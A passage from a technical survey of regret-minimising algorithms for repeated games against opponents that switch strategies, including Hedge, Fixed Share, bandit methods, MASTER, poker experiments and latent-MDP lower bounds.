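The proof needs a finite list that contains the opponent's true strategy, and it excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. It also requires the evidence to rule out every candidate that would change the learner's calculation. A list with both Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov fails this condition because the two behave identically while both players cooperate. Kang's simulations used small lists designed to avoid such pairs. Qwen 3.5-27B, an openly available language model, played copies of itself in five repeated games. Consistent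 with the theory, it could reach an equilibrium of the stage game by predicting only the next move, but it had to reason about the opponent's whole strategy to reach cooperation that depends on future rewards.

Kang defines a strategy as one fixed rule that maps the history of play to moves, and this can be a learning rule. An opponent who changes strategy without notice fits this definition only if the list includes the entire sequence of changes as one strategy. Most learners can't write down such a list, and many can't even be sure that their list contains the opponent's current strategy.

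## Guaranteeing low regret without modelling the opponent

A learner can also work from a list of its own replies instead of a list of opponent strategies. It scores each reply by what that reply would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, and it plays high-scoring replies more often. This guarantees that the learner earns nearly as much as its benchmark against any sequence of opponent moves, whether the opponent switches between fixed strategies, drifts slowly or follows no pattern. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the opponent's strategies or how long each phase lasts.

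How useful the guarantee is depends on the benchmark. The simplest algorithms guarantee low fixed-benchmark regret, but a learner with zero fixed-benchmark regret still misses half of the available winnings against the opponent who plays rock and then paper. Tracking regret is the better target, and small modifications of the simple algorithms are enough to keep it low.

### Hedge

The basic method is exponential weights, also called Hedge. Its literature calls the replies experts. Here the experts are the best responses to the N candidate strategies, and each has a weight that starts at 1/N. The learner picks an expert at random in proportion to the weights and plays its move. It then calculates a loss c_t(i) between 0 and 1 for every expert i, where 0 stands for the best payoff in the game and 1 for the worst. In rock-paper-scissors a win is 0, a tie 0.5 and a defeat 1. The weights change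 as follows:

$$w_{t+1}(i) = \frac{w_t(i)\,e^{-\lambda c_t(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_t(j)\,e^{-\lambda c_t(j)}}$$

The learning rate λ sets how strongly each round affects the weights. The rule resembles Bayes' rule, but it multiplies each weight by a score based on payoff rather than by the probability of the opponent's move. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) point out in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* that the two rules are the same when λ is 1 and an expert's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome.

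The proof of the guarantee is short. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, show that in every round and for every expert i, the learner's average loss is at most

$$c_t(i) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{w_{t+1}(i)}{w_t(i)} + \frac{\lambda}{8}$$

Whenever the learner does clearly worse than expert i, expert i's weight grows. That weight starts at 1/N and cannot exceed 1, so over the whole game it can grow by a factor of at most N. Adding up all T rounds gives a regret of at most ln N/λ + λT/8. The best choice of λ makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes √(T ln N / 2). With 10,000 rounds and 1,000 experts, that is 186 units of loss, or under 2 per cent of the maximum possible loss.

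Hedge fails against a switching opponent for the same reason as fictitious play. After the opponent has played rock for 5,000 rounds, scissors has a cumulative loss of 5,000 units and paper has none. Once the opponent switches to paper, this gap shrinks by only half a unit per round, so scissors would need 10,000 rounds to catch up, but only 5,000 remain.

### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth solved this problem with an algorithm called Fixed Share. After the usual update, the learner takes a fraction α of every expert's weight and divides the total equally among all N experts. If v is the weight after the Hedge update, the new weight is

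$$w_{t+1}(i) = (1-\alpha)\,v_{t+1}(i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

This is the switch step from the Bayesian update, with equal starting probabilities and α in place of the switch probability η. No expert's weight can fall below α/N, so an expert that has done badly for thousands of rounds can regain weight quickly.

In the rock-then-paper game of 10,000 rounds, the best settings for one switch are about λ = 0.13 and α = 0.0001. With these settings, scissors overtakes paper about 110 rounds into the second phase. The learner gives up roughly 110 points in that phase, compared with 5,000 for Hedge.

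A learner with a model of the opponent would have noticed this switch after one round. Fixed Share takes longer because its λ has to be small. Its guarantee must also cover opponents whose moves are mostly noise, and against them a large λ would make the learner shift its weight to whichever experts had recently been lucky. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the learner can do better when the opponent is easy to beat. If the best schedule of experts has a small total loss, that loss replaces T in the main term of the bound, and the learner can use a larger λ. In the rock-then-paper game, the best schedule wins every round, so its loss is zero.

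For ℓ phases, Fixed Share with the best settings guarantees

$$R_{\text{tracking}} \le \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\left(\ell \ln N + \ell \ln\frac{eT}{\ell}\right)}$$

The first term in the brackets accounts for not knowing which expert is best in each phase, and the second for not knowing when the phases begin. With T = 10,000, ℓ = 20 and N = 1,000, the terms are 138 and 144 and the bound is 1,188. This is an average of 59 units per 500-round phase, or about 0.12 per round.

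There is little room to lower Fixed Share's regret bound, although it looks high. Running Hedge with a separate weight for each of the roughly 10^119 possible schedules of 20 phases would give a bound of 1,170. Fixed Share comes within 2 per cent of that with 1,000 weights. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, 2014) reports a proof that no algorithm can have better guarantees than Fixed Share on all time intervals at once.

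The best settings of λ and α depend on the number of phases, which the learner doesn't know, but a wrong guess is tolerable. A learner that expects 20 phases and meets 80 has a regret bound of about 2,840, compared with 2,260 for the right guess. Guessing 20 against an opponent who never switches is relatively worse, with a bound of about 650 compared with 186 for Hedge. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also give a version in which λ and α change during the game, so the user need not fix them in advance.

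All these calculations take the opponent's moves as given, so they show what the learner would have earned by playing differently only if the opponent would have made the same moves regardless.

### Opponents who return to old strategies

Fixed Share treats every phase as new. If the opponent rotates among three strategies, the learner incurs the regret of finding the right expert among 1,000 in all 20 phases, although in 17 of them the right expert is one it has already found.

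Bousquet and Warmuth's learner stores its past weights and distributes the shared fraction α according to a mixture of them instead of equally. Suppose the opponent has used a strategy for a third of the game so far. The best response to it had nearly all the weight during that time, so its average past weight is about one third. When the opponent returns to that strategy, the response restarts from about α/3 instead of α/1,000. With the settings that suit 20 phases and a response that gains half a unit per round on its rival, this saves about 24 rounds at each return.

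The version with the best guarantee divides the shared weight among past rounds in proportion to 1/d, where d is how many rounds ago each one was. It has to store the weights from every past round, or roughly ln t sets of weights at round t if it uses an approximation. A plain average of past weights needs only two sets and did about as well in the experiments.

Those experiments used 20,000 artificial experts who forecast a sequence of zeros and ones. At any time one expert was much better than the rest, with an expected loss of 0.0075 per round compared with 0.083. They show where memory helps:

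- With seven phases of 200 rounds and three good experts, Fixed Share lost about the same amount after every switch. The learner with memory lost less whenever an earlier expert became the best again.
- With ten good experts in rotation, memory was a slight handicap during the first cycle, when every expert was new, and an advantage in the next two.
- With phases of 200 and 50 rounds in alternation, Fixed Share did worse than Hedge, because it could not build up enough weight on the second expert in 50 rounds. The learner with memory let that weight rise a little in each short phase, and after about five of them it could follow the switches.

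The theory is less favourable. Bousquet and Warmuth proved their bounds for losses such as squared error, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues extended them to the kind of losses a game produces. The table gives the resulting regret bounds for a game of 10,000 rounds with 20 phases and 1,000 responses, and, for bounds that depend on it, a pool of three recurring responses. In rock-paper-scissors points, the regret is twice the value shown.

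| Method | Benchmark | Weights | Guaranteed regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Best single response | 1,000 | 186 |
| Fixed Share | Best response in each phase | 1,000 | 1,188 |
| Mixing past weights | Best response in each phase, from a pool of three | About 1,000 | 1,243 |
| Hedge on every schedule with a pool of three | Best response in each phase, from a pool of three | About 10^73 | 919 |

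The bound for mixing past weights is slightly worse than the one for Fixed Share, although its benchmark is easier. The proof for mixing past weights adds two terms for the timing of each switch, one to mark the switch and one to find the right moment in the past. The second term is larger here than the term for picking one response out of 1,000 would be. Mixing past weights gives a better bound only when the list has roughly 10,000 responses or more.

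The last row shows what perfect use of the pool could achieve. Bousquet and Warmuth discuss Yoav Freund's idea for achieving this with less computation, which is to run Fixed Share separately on every set of three responses. With 1,000 responses, that still requires about 166 million sets. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) narrowed the gap with an algorithm whose running time per round grows only linearly with the number of experts. In 2026, Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan extended this benchmark to problems with a continuous range of decisions.

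### When the learner sees only its own payoff

Hedge and Fixed Share require the loss of every expert after every round, but in many games the learner sees only what its own choice earned. A poker player who folds doesn't learn how another line of play would have ended, and a conditional opponent reveals only how it reacts to what the learner did. In such games, the learner can treat the candidate responses as the arms of a multi-armed bandit.

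EXP3.S adapts Fixed Share to this case. It divides the observed payoff by the probability with which the learner chose that option, and counts the others as zero. The estimates are right on average but very noisy for options that the learner seldom chooses, so it has to keep choosing all of them from time to time. Garivier and Moulines quote its bound, which requires knowing the number of switches S:

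$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{NT\,(S\ln(NT) + e)}$$

N now appears directly under the square root as well as inside the logarithm, so the bound grows much faster with the number of options. With 10,000 rounds, 19 switches and three options, the bound is about 6,400. With 1,000 options it is about 146,000, which is more than the learner could lose in 10,000 rounds, and the game would have to last about 3 million rounds before the bound became informative. A better algorithm could not solve this problem, because each phase lasts 500 rounds and the learner cannot try all 1,000 options even once before the opponent switches.

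Garivier and Moulines studied two simpler methods that keep UCB-1's bonus for rarely tried options but give old rounds less weight. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last τ rounds for its estimates. Discounted UCB uses all rounds but multiplies each one's weight by γ for every round that has passed since. For 10,000 rounds and 19 switches, their formulas set τ to about 139 and γ to 0.989, which gives discounted UCB a memory of about 92 rounds.

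With these settings, the number of times the learner plays an inferior option grows with the square root of ST, apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound for switching bandits, but the constant contains 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap in payoff between the best option and that inferior option. The bound is therefore useless when two options have nearly equal payoffs. The methods also assume that payoffs are random draws from a distribution that stays fixed within each phase, whereas the guarantee for EXP3.S holds for any sequence of payoffs.

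In simulations, EXP3.S's generality led to higher regret than that of the two UCB methods. In the game of 10,000 rounds with three options and two changes, both UCB methods responded to the changes much sooner than EXP3.S and quickly settled on the best option. They also had lower regret when the payoff of one option rose and fell in smooth cycles. All three algorithms were tuned to the length of the game, and in the first game to the number of changes as well. If the opponent really does draw its actions from a fixed distribution within each phase, a learner does better by using that structure.

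### Scheduled restarts and MASTER

Against a conditional opponent, the learner faces a decision process in which each move also affects later rounds. UCRL2, a standard algorithm for such processes, keeps a range of plausible values for every transition probability and reward, and plans as if the most favourable values were true. The simplest way to use it against a switching opponent is to erase everything it has learned at fixed intervals.

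If the learner restarts every B rounds, learning afresh adds about √B regret per block, or T/√B over T rounds. A switch in the middle of a block can add up to about B more, so ℓ switches can add about ℓB. The sum is smallest when B is about (T/ℓ)^(2/3), which gives total regret of about ℓ^(1/3)T^(2/3). DiGiovanni and Tewari give the bound for UCRL2 in this form, multiplied by DS√A, where S is the number of states, A is the number of moves and D is the diameter, the average time the best route takes between the two states that are furthest apart. For T = 10,000 and ℓ = 20, the learner would restart every 63 rounds, and ℓ^(1/3)T^(2/3) is about 1,260, compared with 447 for the lower bound of √(ℓT).

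Wei and Luo (2021) point out in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* that fixed windows and fixed discounts can do no better than this outside simple bandit problems, even when the learner knows ℓ. Their algorithm, MASTER, achieves √(ℓT) regret without knowing ℓ, because it restarts only when it detects evidence of a change. It works with any base algorithm that reports an optimistic estimate of the best obtainable payoff, as UCB methods do.

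MASTER divides play into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Within a block it schedules extra copies of the base algorithm with different lengths, at random times. For a base algorithm whose average regret falls like 1/√t, a block of 1,024 rounds contains copies like these:

| Length of copy | Possible starting times | Chance of a copy at each | Expected number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1,024 | 1/32 | 32 |
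| 16 rounds | 64 | 1/8 | 8 |
| 256 rounds | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 1,024 rounds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In each round the learner follows the shortest copy scheduled for that round, and the others pause. Short copies come often and can reveal large changes quickly, and long copies come rarely and can reveal small ones. MASTER runs two tests after every round and starts again if either fails:

1. If a copy has just finished and its average payoff is well above the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block, something must have improved.
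2. If the learner's average payoff in the block is well below the optimistic estimates, something must have become worse.

Test 1 deals with shadowing. After a switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat, for example, a new copy of the base algorithm knows nothing about the past, so it tries cooperation, earns more reward, and ends with an average higher than the old estimates allowed. The copies serve the same purpose as drift exploration, but their schedule doesn't depend on the switch rate.

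The regret is at most the smaller of two quantities, up to logarithmic factors and constants: √(ℓT), and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, where Δ now stands for the total amount by which payoffs change. The second can be much smaller when the opponent's strategy drifts gradually. Suppose a player who uses only rock and paper moves steadily from 80 per cent rock to 20 per cent over 10,000 rounds. Every round begins a new phase, so √(ℓT) is 10,000, the length of the game. But on a scale from 0 to 1, no reply's payoff changes by more than 0.6 in total, so the second quantity is about 490.

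MASTER needs no prior knowledge in bandits or in games that restart in episodes. In one long game against a conditional opponent, it has to be given either the largest diameter D or the number or amount of changes. Without any of these, the regret grows by a further T^(3/4), which is 1,000 for T = 10,000. The guarantee also requires every state to be reachable from every other. Bully violates this because it always defects, so the learner can never reach a state in which Bully has just cooperated, and D is infinite. If Bully cooperates by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, D is about 100.

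The other problem is the size of the tests' margins. In a game of 10,000 rounds with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the formulas in Wei and Luo's proof give margins of at least 142 for test 1 and 47 for test 2. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can fail, and MASTER would restart only at the end of each block. With these formulas, even test 2 could not detect anything in a game shorter than about 450 million rounds. According to *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, MASTER checks for consequences of a change because a learner without prior knowledge cannot identify the moment when the environment has changed too much. A user could choose smaller margins by hand, as DiGiovanni and Tewari did with the threshold of TSMG, but the proof would no longer apply.

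### Choosing among prepared poker responses

The bandit bounds suggest preparing a few good responses in advance and learning as much as possible from each round. *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) does both for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

They started from the records of 13 programs that had played in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each. For every program they computed a response that would exploit it but would lose only about a tenth of a big blind per hand, measured in a simplified version of the game, to an opponent who played perfectly against that response. The same computation produced an imitation of each program to practise against. They then chose four of the responses, adding at each step the one that most improved the best available result against the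 imitations.

During a match, the learner chose among the responses with a modified version of Exp4, an exponential-weights algorithm for bandits with expert advice. It played a weighted mixture of all its responses, so it could estimate from every hand what each response would have earned. It also worked out how the hand would have ended if it had held other private cards or folded earlier. Together these estimates bring the learner close to full information. Each response kept a weight of at least 2 per cent. With four responses, this floor corresponds to an α of 0.08 in Fixed Share, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that a floor and a share give almost the same tracking guarantee.

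The table gives average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, over matches of 3,000 hands. The margin of error is about 7 or less, except for the UCB player, where it is about 13 in the first column.

| Player | Against the 4 imitations behind the small set | Against all 13 imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 369 | 174 |
| Best single response of the four | 606 | – |
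| One response to the pooled records | 683 | 275 |
| UCB, choosing among 4 | 680 | 275 |
| Exp4, choosing among 13 | 660 | 290 |
| Exp4, choosing among 4 | 733 | 293 |

Most of the gain came from preparation before the match. One fixed response to the pooled records earned 314 more than the near-equilibrium strategy against the four imitations, and adapting during the match added another 50. Against all 13 opponents, the fixed response earned 101 more and adapting added another 18.

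Bard and colleagues then entered the player in a rerun of the 2011 competition, against programs it had no records of. With four responses it averaged 317, ahead of Calamari, the actual winner, at 277. In the same position, the group's original entry had come third with 224. With 13 responses the player averaged 290, too close to Calamari's 275 for a clear win.

The imitations never changed strategy during a match, so those results measure how fast Exp4 finds a good response, not how well it follows a switch. The floor on the weights would help it follow a switch, but it also keeps some weight on responses other than the best, and that share grows with the number of responses. It is always at least 6 per cent with four responses and at least 24 per cent with 13, which may explain part of the larger set's poorer result against the four imitations.

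## How the guarantees depend on the number of candidate strategies

In the rerun of the 2011 poker competition, the player with 13 prepared responses won less per hand than the player with four. A longer list of candidates can therefore hurt, and how fast the regret bound grows with the number of candidates, N, depends heavily on the algorithm. Hedge's bound rises by only 41 per cent when N goes from 1,000 to a million. The bound for EXP3.S grows with √N, so the same change raises it more than thirtyfold.

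The difference comes from how the learner finds out which strategy it faces. A long list of candidates reduces the learner's payoff only slightly if the opponent's ordinary moves reveal its strategy. If the learner has to run a separate test for each candidate, and each test sacrifices a lot of payoff, the total loss can exceed what the whole game is worth.

### When ordinary moves reveal the strategy

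Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays a favourite move with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. Each rock triples the odds that the favourite is rock rather than paper, and each paper divides them by three. If the favourite is rock, the logarithm of these odds rises by 0.6 ln 3 − 0.2 ln 3, or about 0.44, per round on average. This average is the information per round, d, which statisticians call relative entropy.

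After t rounds, the odds on any one wrong candidate have typically shrunk to about e^(−dt), and the odds on all the wrong candidates together to about N times that. The learner can name the strategy with an error probability of δ once this product has fallen to δ, which takes about

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{d}$$

rounds. With an error of 1 per cent, that is 13 rounds for three candidates and 24 for 300. These are rough averages for a learner that stops as soon as it is sure enough. A learner that has to fix the number of rounds in advance needs more, but 47 rounds are always enough for three candidates and 91 for 300. The formula also gives the delay after a switch, with the switch probability η in place of δ, because the switch step keeps every candidate's probability near η/N or above.

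The figures for 300 candidates are slightly too optimistic. With three moves, at most three candidates can have different favourite moves in any one round, so most of the 300 must be conditional strategies that sometimes agree. If two candidates share a favourite in a third of rounds, d falls to 0.29 and the learner needs 35 rounds instead of 24. But an outdated reply is then also right more often. With or without this overlap, lengthening the list from 3 to 300 loses the learner about 6 points per switch. Over 10,000 rounds with 19 switches, that is about 120 of the 4,000 points that a perfectly informed player would earn.

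Making the candidates more similar slows the learner far more than adding candidates does. If each candidate plays its favourite move with probability 0.4 and each other move with probability 0.3, d drops to 0.029. The learner then needs about 200 rounds to tell three candidates apart and about 360 to tell 300 apart.

*Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a related problem, that no method can avoid this dependence on N. The learner faces one of N decision processes, drawn afresh for each episode, and doesn't know the processes in advance. For any two of them, the probabilities of what comes next are at least a distance g apart in every state and after every move. To learn from a reasonable number of episodes, the learner needs episodes of at least about ln(N/ε)/g² rounds, where ε is the shortfall in payoff that it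 tolerates. Episodes only slightly longer are sufficient. For similar strategies, d is proportional to g², so this is the same formula in another form.

However, the condition fails whenever shadowing is possible, as when the learner keeps defecting and the opponent may be using either Bully or Tit-for-Tat. In the states it visits, the learner then gets no information about which strategy it faces, and the formula gives no finite value.

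### Memoryless opponents and the number of replies

A learner only needs to know the best response to the strategy it faces, not which strategy it is. The best response to a memoryless strategy is always a single move. In rock-paper-scissors, the infinitely many memoryless strategies therefore fall into three groups, according to whether the best response is rock, paper or scissors. Once the number of candidates N exceeds the learner's number of moves, adding more does not change the guarantee.

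The learner can then run Hedge directly on its moves. Freund and Schapire (1995) introduced the algorithm in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. Blum and Mansour state the guarantees for repeated games against the best fixed action. In a game of 10,000 rounds, replacing 1,000 candidates with three moves lowers Hedge's bound from 186 to 74. For Fixed Share with 20 phases, the bound falls only from 1,188 to 912, because most of it comes from not knowing when the switches happen.

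Against an opponent whose moves depend on earlier rounds, the learner needs strategies that do the same, and the number of these grows quickly with how far back they look. In a game with two moves per player, there are 16 deterministic strategies that look back one round, 65,536 that look back two, and about 2 × 10^19 that look back three. Hedge's regret bound would still be only about 470 over 10,000 rounds with the largest of these sets, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of strategies, which is about 44. But Hedge has to know what every strategy would have earned, and the learner can't observe this against such an opponent.

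### An opponent with a secret sequence

Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, show how severe this problem can be. Their opponent plays the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, and defects until the learner has played one particular sequence of moves. It then cooperates for as long as the learner defects, so the learner earns 4 a round. If the learner cooperates, the opponent goes back to defecting until the learner plays the sequence again. Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*, call such an opponent a combination lock and credit the argument to Fortnow and Whang.

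With a sequence of H = 10 moves, there are 2^10 = 1,024 candidates. Until the learner plays the right sequence, all remaining candidates correctly predict that the opponent will defect. Each round rules out at most one candidate, whereas in the rock-paper-scissors example each round divided the odds on all the wrong candidates by about 1.5 on average.

The learner can save time by overlapping its attempts, since every move after the ninth completes a new sequence of ten. It then needs at most 1,033 rounds to find the right one, and about 520 on average, but it has to cooperate in half of them and earns only 0.5 points a round while it searches. It earns about 1,800 points less than a player who knows the sequence.

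A learner that searches for the opponent's secret sequence of moves can do worse than one that always defects. Suppose the opponent chooses a new ten-move sequence every 200 rounds. The learner finds it in fewer than one phase in five, usually with little time left to benefit. Compared with always defecting, it loses about 91 points per phase on the search and gains back an average of 53 per phase by finding the sequence. This kind of search beats always defecting only if phases last more than about 310 rounds, and each additional secret move roughly doubles that length.

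Methods that don't use a list of candidate strategies have the same problem. A learner that models the opponent as a decision process has to include its own last ten moves in the state, which makes 1,024 states. The bound for UCRL2 grows in proportion to the number of states, which takes the place of the number of candidates.

### Why most opponents are easier

Two features make the secret sequence so costly, and many games or opponents lack at least one of them.

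In some games, the opponent decides how much the learner can earn. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner can get 4 if the opponent cooperates but at most 1 if it defects. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the learner wins if the coins match, so it could win every round by predicting the opponent's move. Fortnow and Whang prove that a learner can learn to win this game against any deterministic opponent in a number of rounds that is polynomial in the opponent's number of internal states. Each loss helps the learner by showing that its current model of the opponent is wrong.

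Rock-paper-scissors is a game of the same type. However, Freund and colleagues point out that an opponent can bring the problem back by choosing its moves at random until the learner enters the secret sequence, and then playing predictably.

The other feature is that the profitable state is hard to reach. Freund and colleagues measure this by the cover time, the number of random moves by the learner after which the opponent has more likely than not visited all of its internal states, whichever one it started in. The cover time is 2 rounds for Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, and about 700 or more for a secret sequence of ten moves. They prove that if the cover time is small, a learner can come close to the best possible payoff in any game after a polynomial number of rounds. This result allows the opponent to randomise its moves, but not its transitions between internal states.

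The learner can't see the opponent's internal state, so the algorithm looks for a homing sequence, a series of the learner's moves after which the opponent's replies show which state it has reached. If those replies are random, the learner repeats the series many times and averages the results.

This theorem assumes that the opponent never switches. If the opponent does switch, the learner may have to visit all the states again in every phase, so the phases must be much longer than the cover time.

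### A few simple strategies, drawn at random

An opponent can produce the same effect as a secret sequence with a handful of simple strategies. Liu and colleagues, whose rock-then-paper game appeared earlier, study this in Markov games that consist of K episodes of H rounds each. The opponent can change its strategy between episodes but not within one. The learner sees the opponent's moves and is measured against the best single strategy for all K episodes.

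Against an opponent who never switches but can react to everything that has happened in the episode, the learner's regret is at least on the order of min(K, 2^H), even in a game of fixed small size. The proof uses another secret sequence. In each round, only one of the learner's four moves is right, and nothing the learner sees before the last round shows whether all its moves so far have been right.

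The next lower bound restricts the opponent to strategies that depend only on the current state and the round number within the episode. The opponent has just H of these, unknown to the learner, and draws one at random for each episode. The regret is still at least on the order of min(K, 2^H)/H, even though the benchmark includes only strategies of the same simple kind as the opponent's. With H = 30 rounds per episode, the regret can keep growing in proportion to K for about a billion episodes.

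The proof turns a different problem, called a latent Markov decision process, into a game. In that problem, nature draws one of N decision processes at the start of each episode and doesn't tell the learner which. Liu and colleagues spread each round of it over two rounds of the game:

1. Before the episode, the opponent secretly draws one of the N processes.
2. In the first round of each pair, the learner makes its move, and the game's new state records that move together with the old state.
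3. In the second round, the opponent chooses the next state and the learner's reward, with the probabilities that the drawn process prescribes.

The learner sees all the opponent's moves, but they reveal only the next state and the reward, which it would also see in the latent process. An algorithm that learns to play this game well can therefore also solve the latent process.

### What hidden strategies cost

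When the opponent picks its strategy at random, the draw can hide what the learner needs to know. For example, an opponent might have two strategies and use each in half of the episodes. Under one, the learner sees a red card if it moves left and a blue card if it moves right. Under the other, the colours are reversed. Over many episodes, both moves bring up red half the time, so the learner can't tell from this round's statistics that the opponent has two strategies. It can discover that only by relating its move and the card to what happens later in the same episode.

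Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, construct a case in which the learner has to get a whole sequence of N moves right. Every wrong sequence earns nothing and provides no information, and the right one pays off under only one of the N hidden processes. With S states and A moves, finding a strategy within ε of the best takes at least on the order of

$$\frac{(SA/N)^N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

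episodes. If S × A is 100, the numerator is 2,500 for two hidden processes, 3.2 million for five and 10 billion for ten.

This bound is exponential in the number of hidden processes but not in the length of the episode. Liu and colleagues obtain 2^H because they give their opponent as many strategies as an episode has rounds. The bound is much smaller for an opponent with only two or three strategies.

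Until 2024, every algorithm that made no special assumptions needed on the order of A^H episodes, whatever the number of hidden processes. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such algorithm that needs a number of episodes polynomial in S, A and H for any fixed N, though the exponent grows with N as 2N − 1. The learner keeps all the models that fit its data and looks for a strategy for which two of them make different predictions. It then plays combinations of the strategies it has tested, switching between them up to 2N − 1 times within an episode, and discards the models that no longer fit. That many switches are enough because two mixtures of N processes that match on all such combinations also match closely on every other strategy.

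The result settles a theoretical question but offers little practical assurance. For the prisoner's dilemma with three strategies, four states and episodes of ten rounds, the formula requires more than 10^68 episodes, even without its constants and logarithmic factors. BPR+ recognised the same three strategies within a few rounds, but it started with models of them, and the strategies behave very differently from one another. The theorem assumes no prior knowledge and must hold for the worst possible set of three strategies.

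### Help that removes the exponential

Finding out the hidden strategy helps the learner even after the episode has ended. Kwon and colleagues showed in 2021 that if the learner finds out after each episode which process it faced, its regret is at most on the order of HS√(NAHK), so N now appears only under a square root. They reach the same rate without this help if every two processes differ clearly in every state, the episodes are long enough and the learner starts with a rough model of each process. Chen and colleagues later reduced the required episode length from about 1/g⁴ to 1/g². For g = 0.1, leaving out logarithms, the length falls from 10,000 rounds to 100.

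The regret guarantee is worse when the learner gets the information before the episode. In *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2023), the learner receives a weak hint at the start of each episode, such as an incomplete profile of the person it is dealing with. The exponential dependence on N disappears, but regret grows like K^(2/3), and the researchers prove that no algorithm can do better without that exponential dependence. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, K^(2/3) is 10,000 and √K is 1,000. Regret is higher because the learner is compared with an ideal player who also uses the hint, not because the hint makes the learner play worse. Against a benchmark that ignores the hint, their algorithm achieves √K.

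### When the opponent reveals its strategy after each episode

Liu and colleagues also study an opponent who shows its complete strategy after each episode. Few real opponents would do this, but the assumption separates the difficulty of recognising a strategy from the difficulty of finding a good reply to it.

Their learner runs exponential weights over a list of replies. Since it knows which strategy the opponent has just used, it can estimate what every reply would have earned and update all the weights. If the benchmark includes only replies that depend on just the current state and the round number, the regret is of order √(H⁴S²AK), where A now counts pairs of moves. This bound doesn't depend on N, for the same reason that N stops mattering against memoryless opponents. The number of such replies is limited, and the regret depends on that number only through its logarithm.

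The benchmark becomes harder if it can include replies that react to the whole episode so far. Such a reply can spend the first few rounds finding out which strategy the opponent has drawn and then exploit it, which makes it a much stronger rival than the best single move in the rock-then-paper game. The learner therefore builds its list from best responses to mixtures of the strategies it has seen, because the best single reply in hindsight is always a best response to the mixture that the opponent actually played. It rebuilds the list and resets the weights whenever a new strategy appears. The regret is at most on the order of

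$$H\sqrt{K\left(S^2AH^2 + N\,SAH + N^2\right)}$$

The number of possible mixtures grows exponentially with the number of strategies N, so its logarithm contributes one factor of N to the bound. The learner may also have to start over up to N times, which contributes a second factor and gives the N² term. The bound still grows more slowly than K as long as N grows more slowly than √K.

In a million episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, each ten rounds long and with rewards between 0 and 1, the learner can earn at most 10 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.8 million for three strategies and 1.8 million for 100. For 1,000 strategies, which is √K where K is the number of episodes, the bound is 10.8 million. It guarantees nothing in that case because it exceeds the most the learner can earn.

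If the opponent has 2^H strategies, the exponential bound applies again, even though the opponent reveals them. In the proof, each strategy is a fixed list of H heads or tails, and the learner earns 1 if it matches the last coin. The opponent draws a new list at random for each episode, so every learner wins half of the episodes on average. But a reply chosen in hindsight can use a table that gives the last coin for each sequence of earlier coins. While the number of episodes K is below 2^(H−2), most sequences that have come up have done so only once, and the table is right in at least three quarters of the episodes on average, so the expected regret is at least K/4.

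This result is less informative about learning than the secret sequence. The secret sequence offers a real opportunity that a luckier learner would have found. Here the last coin is random, so no learner could have predicted it. The benchmark does well only because it is fitted to past outcomes, much as a benchmark that may change its move in every round beats a purely random opponent.

### Enough data but too much computation

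All these results are stated in rounds or episodes and place no limit on the learner's computing time. Liu and colleagues prove that limited computing time can put low regret out of reach even when the learner has enough data. In their setting, the learner knows the game and the opponent's strategies, which are only about as numerous as the rounds in an episode. After each episode it finds out which strategy the opponent drew, and its regret is measured only against simple replies. Still, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee regret of order K^(1−c) for any c > 0, even allowing factors polynomial in the size of the game. This holds unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

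The proof encodes 3-SAT in the game. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that they meet every condition in a list, with conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The learner sets one variable per round, and each of the opponent's strategies stands for one condition. The learner wins the episode if its settings meet the condition the opponent has drawn. The score of a learner with low regret therefore shows whether some assignment meets all the conditions. If one does, the benchmark wins every episode, and the learner must win nearly every one. If none does, the learner must lose a noticeable share of episodes.

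The published construction has a gap. The opponent's moves reveal its condition, so a learner who watches them can meet the condition by setting a later variable. The argument still holds for learners that look only at the current state, and it would hold for all learners if the opponent announced in each round only whether its condition had been met.

Economists had reached similar conclusions about simpler opponents. An automaton is a strategy, such as Tit-for-Tat, with a finite number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, shows that finding the best response to known automata is easy if the number of players is fixed and hard otherwise. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games with mixed strategies*, considers a learner that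 doesn't know which automaton the other player has chosen. Finding the best response is then hard in general but takes polynomial time if the number of possible automata is known in advance.
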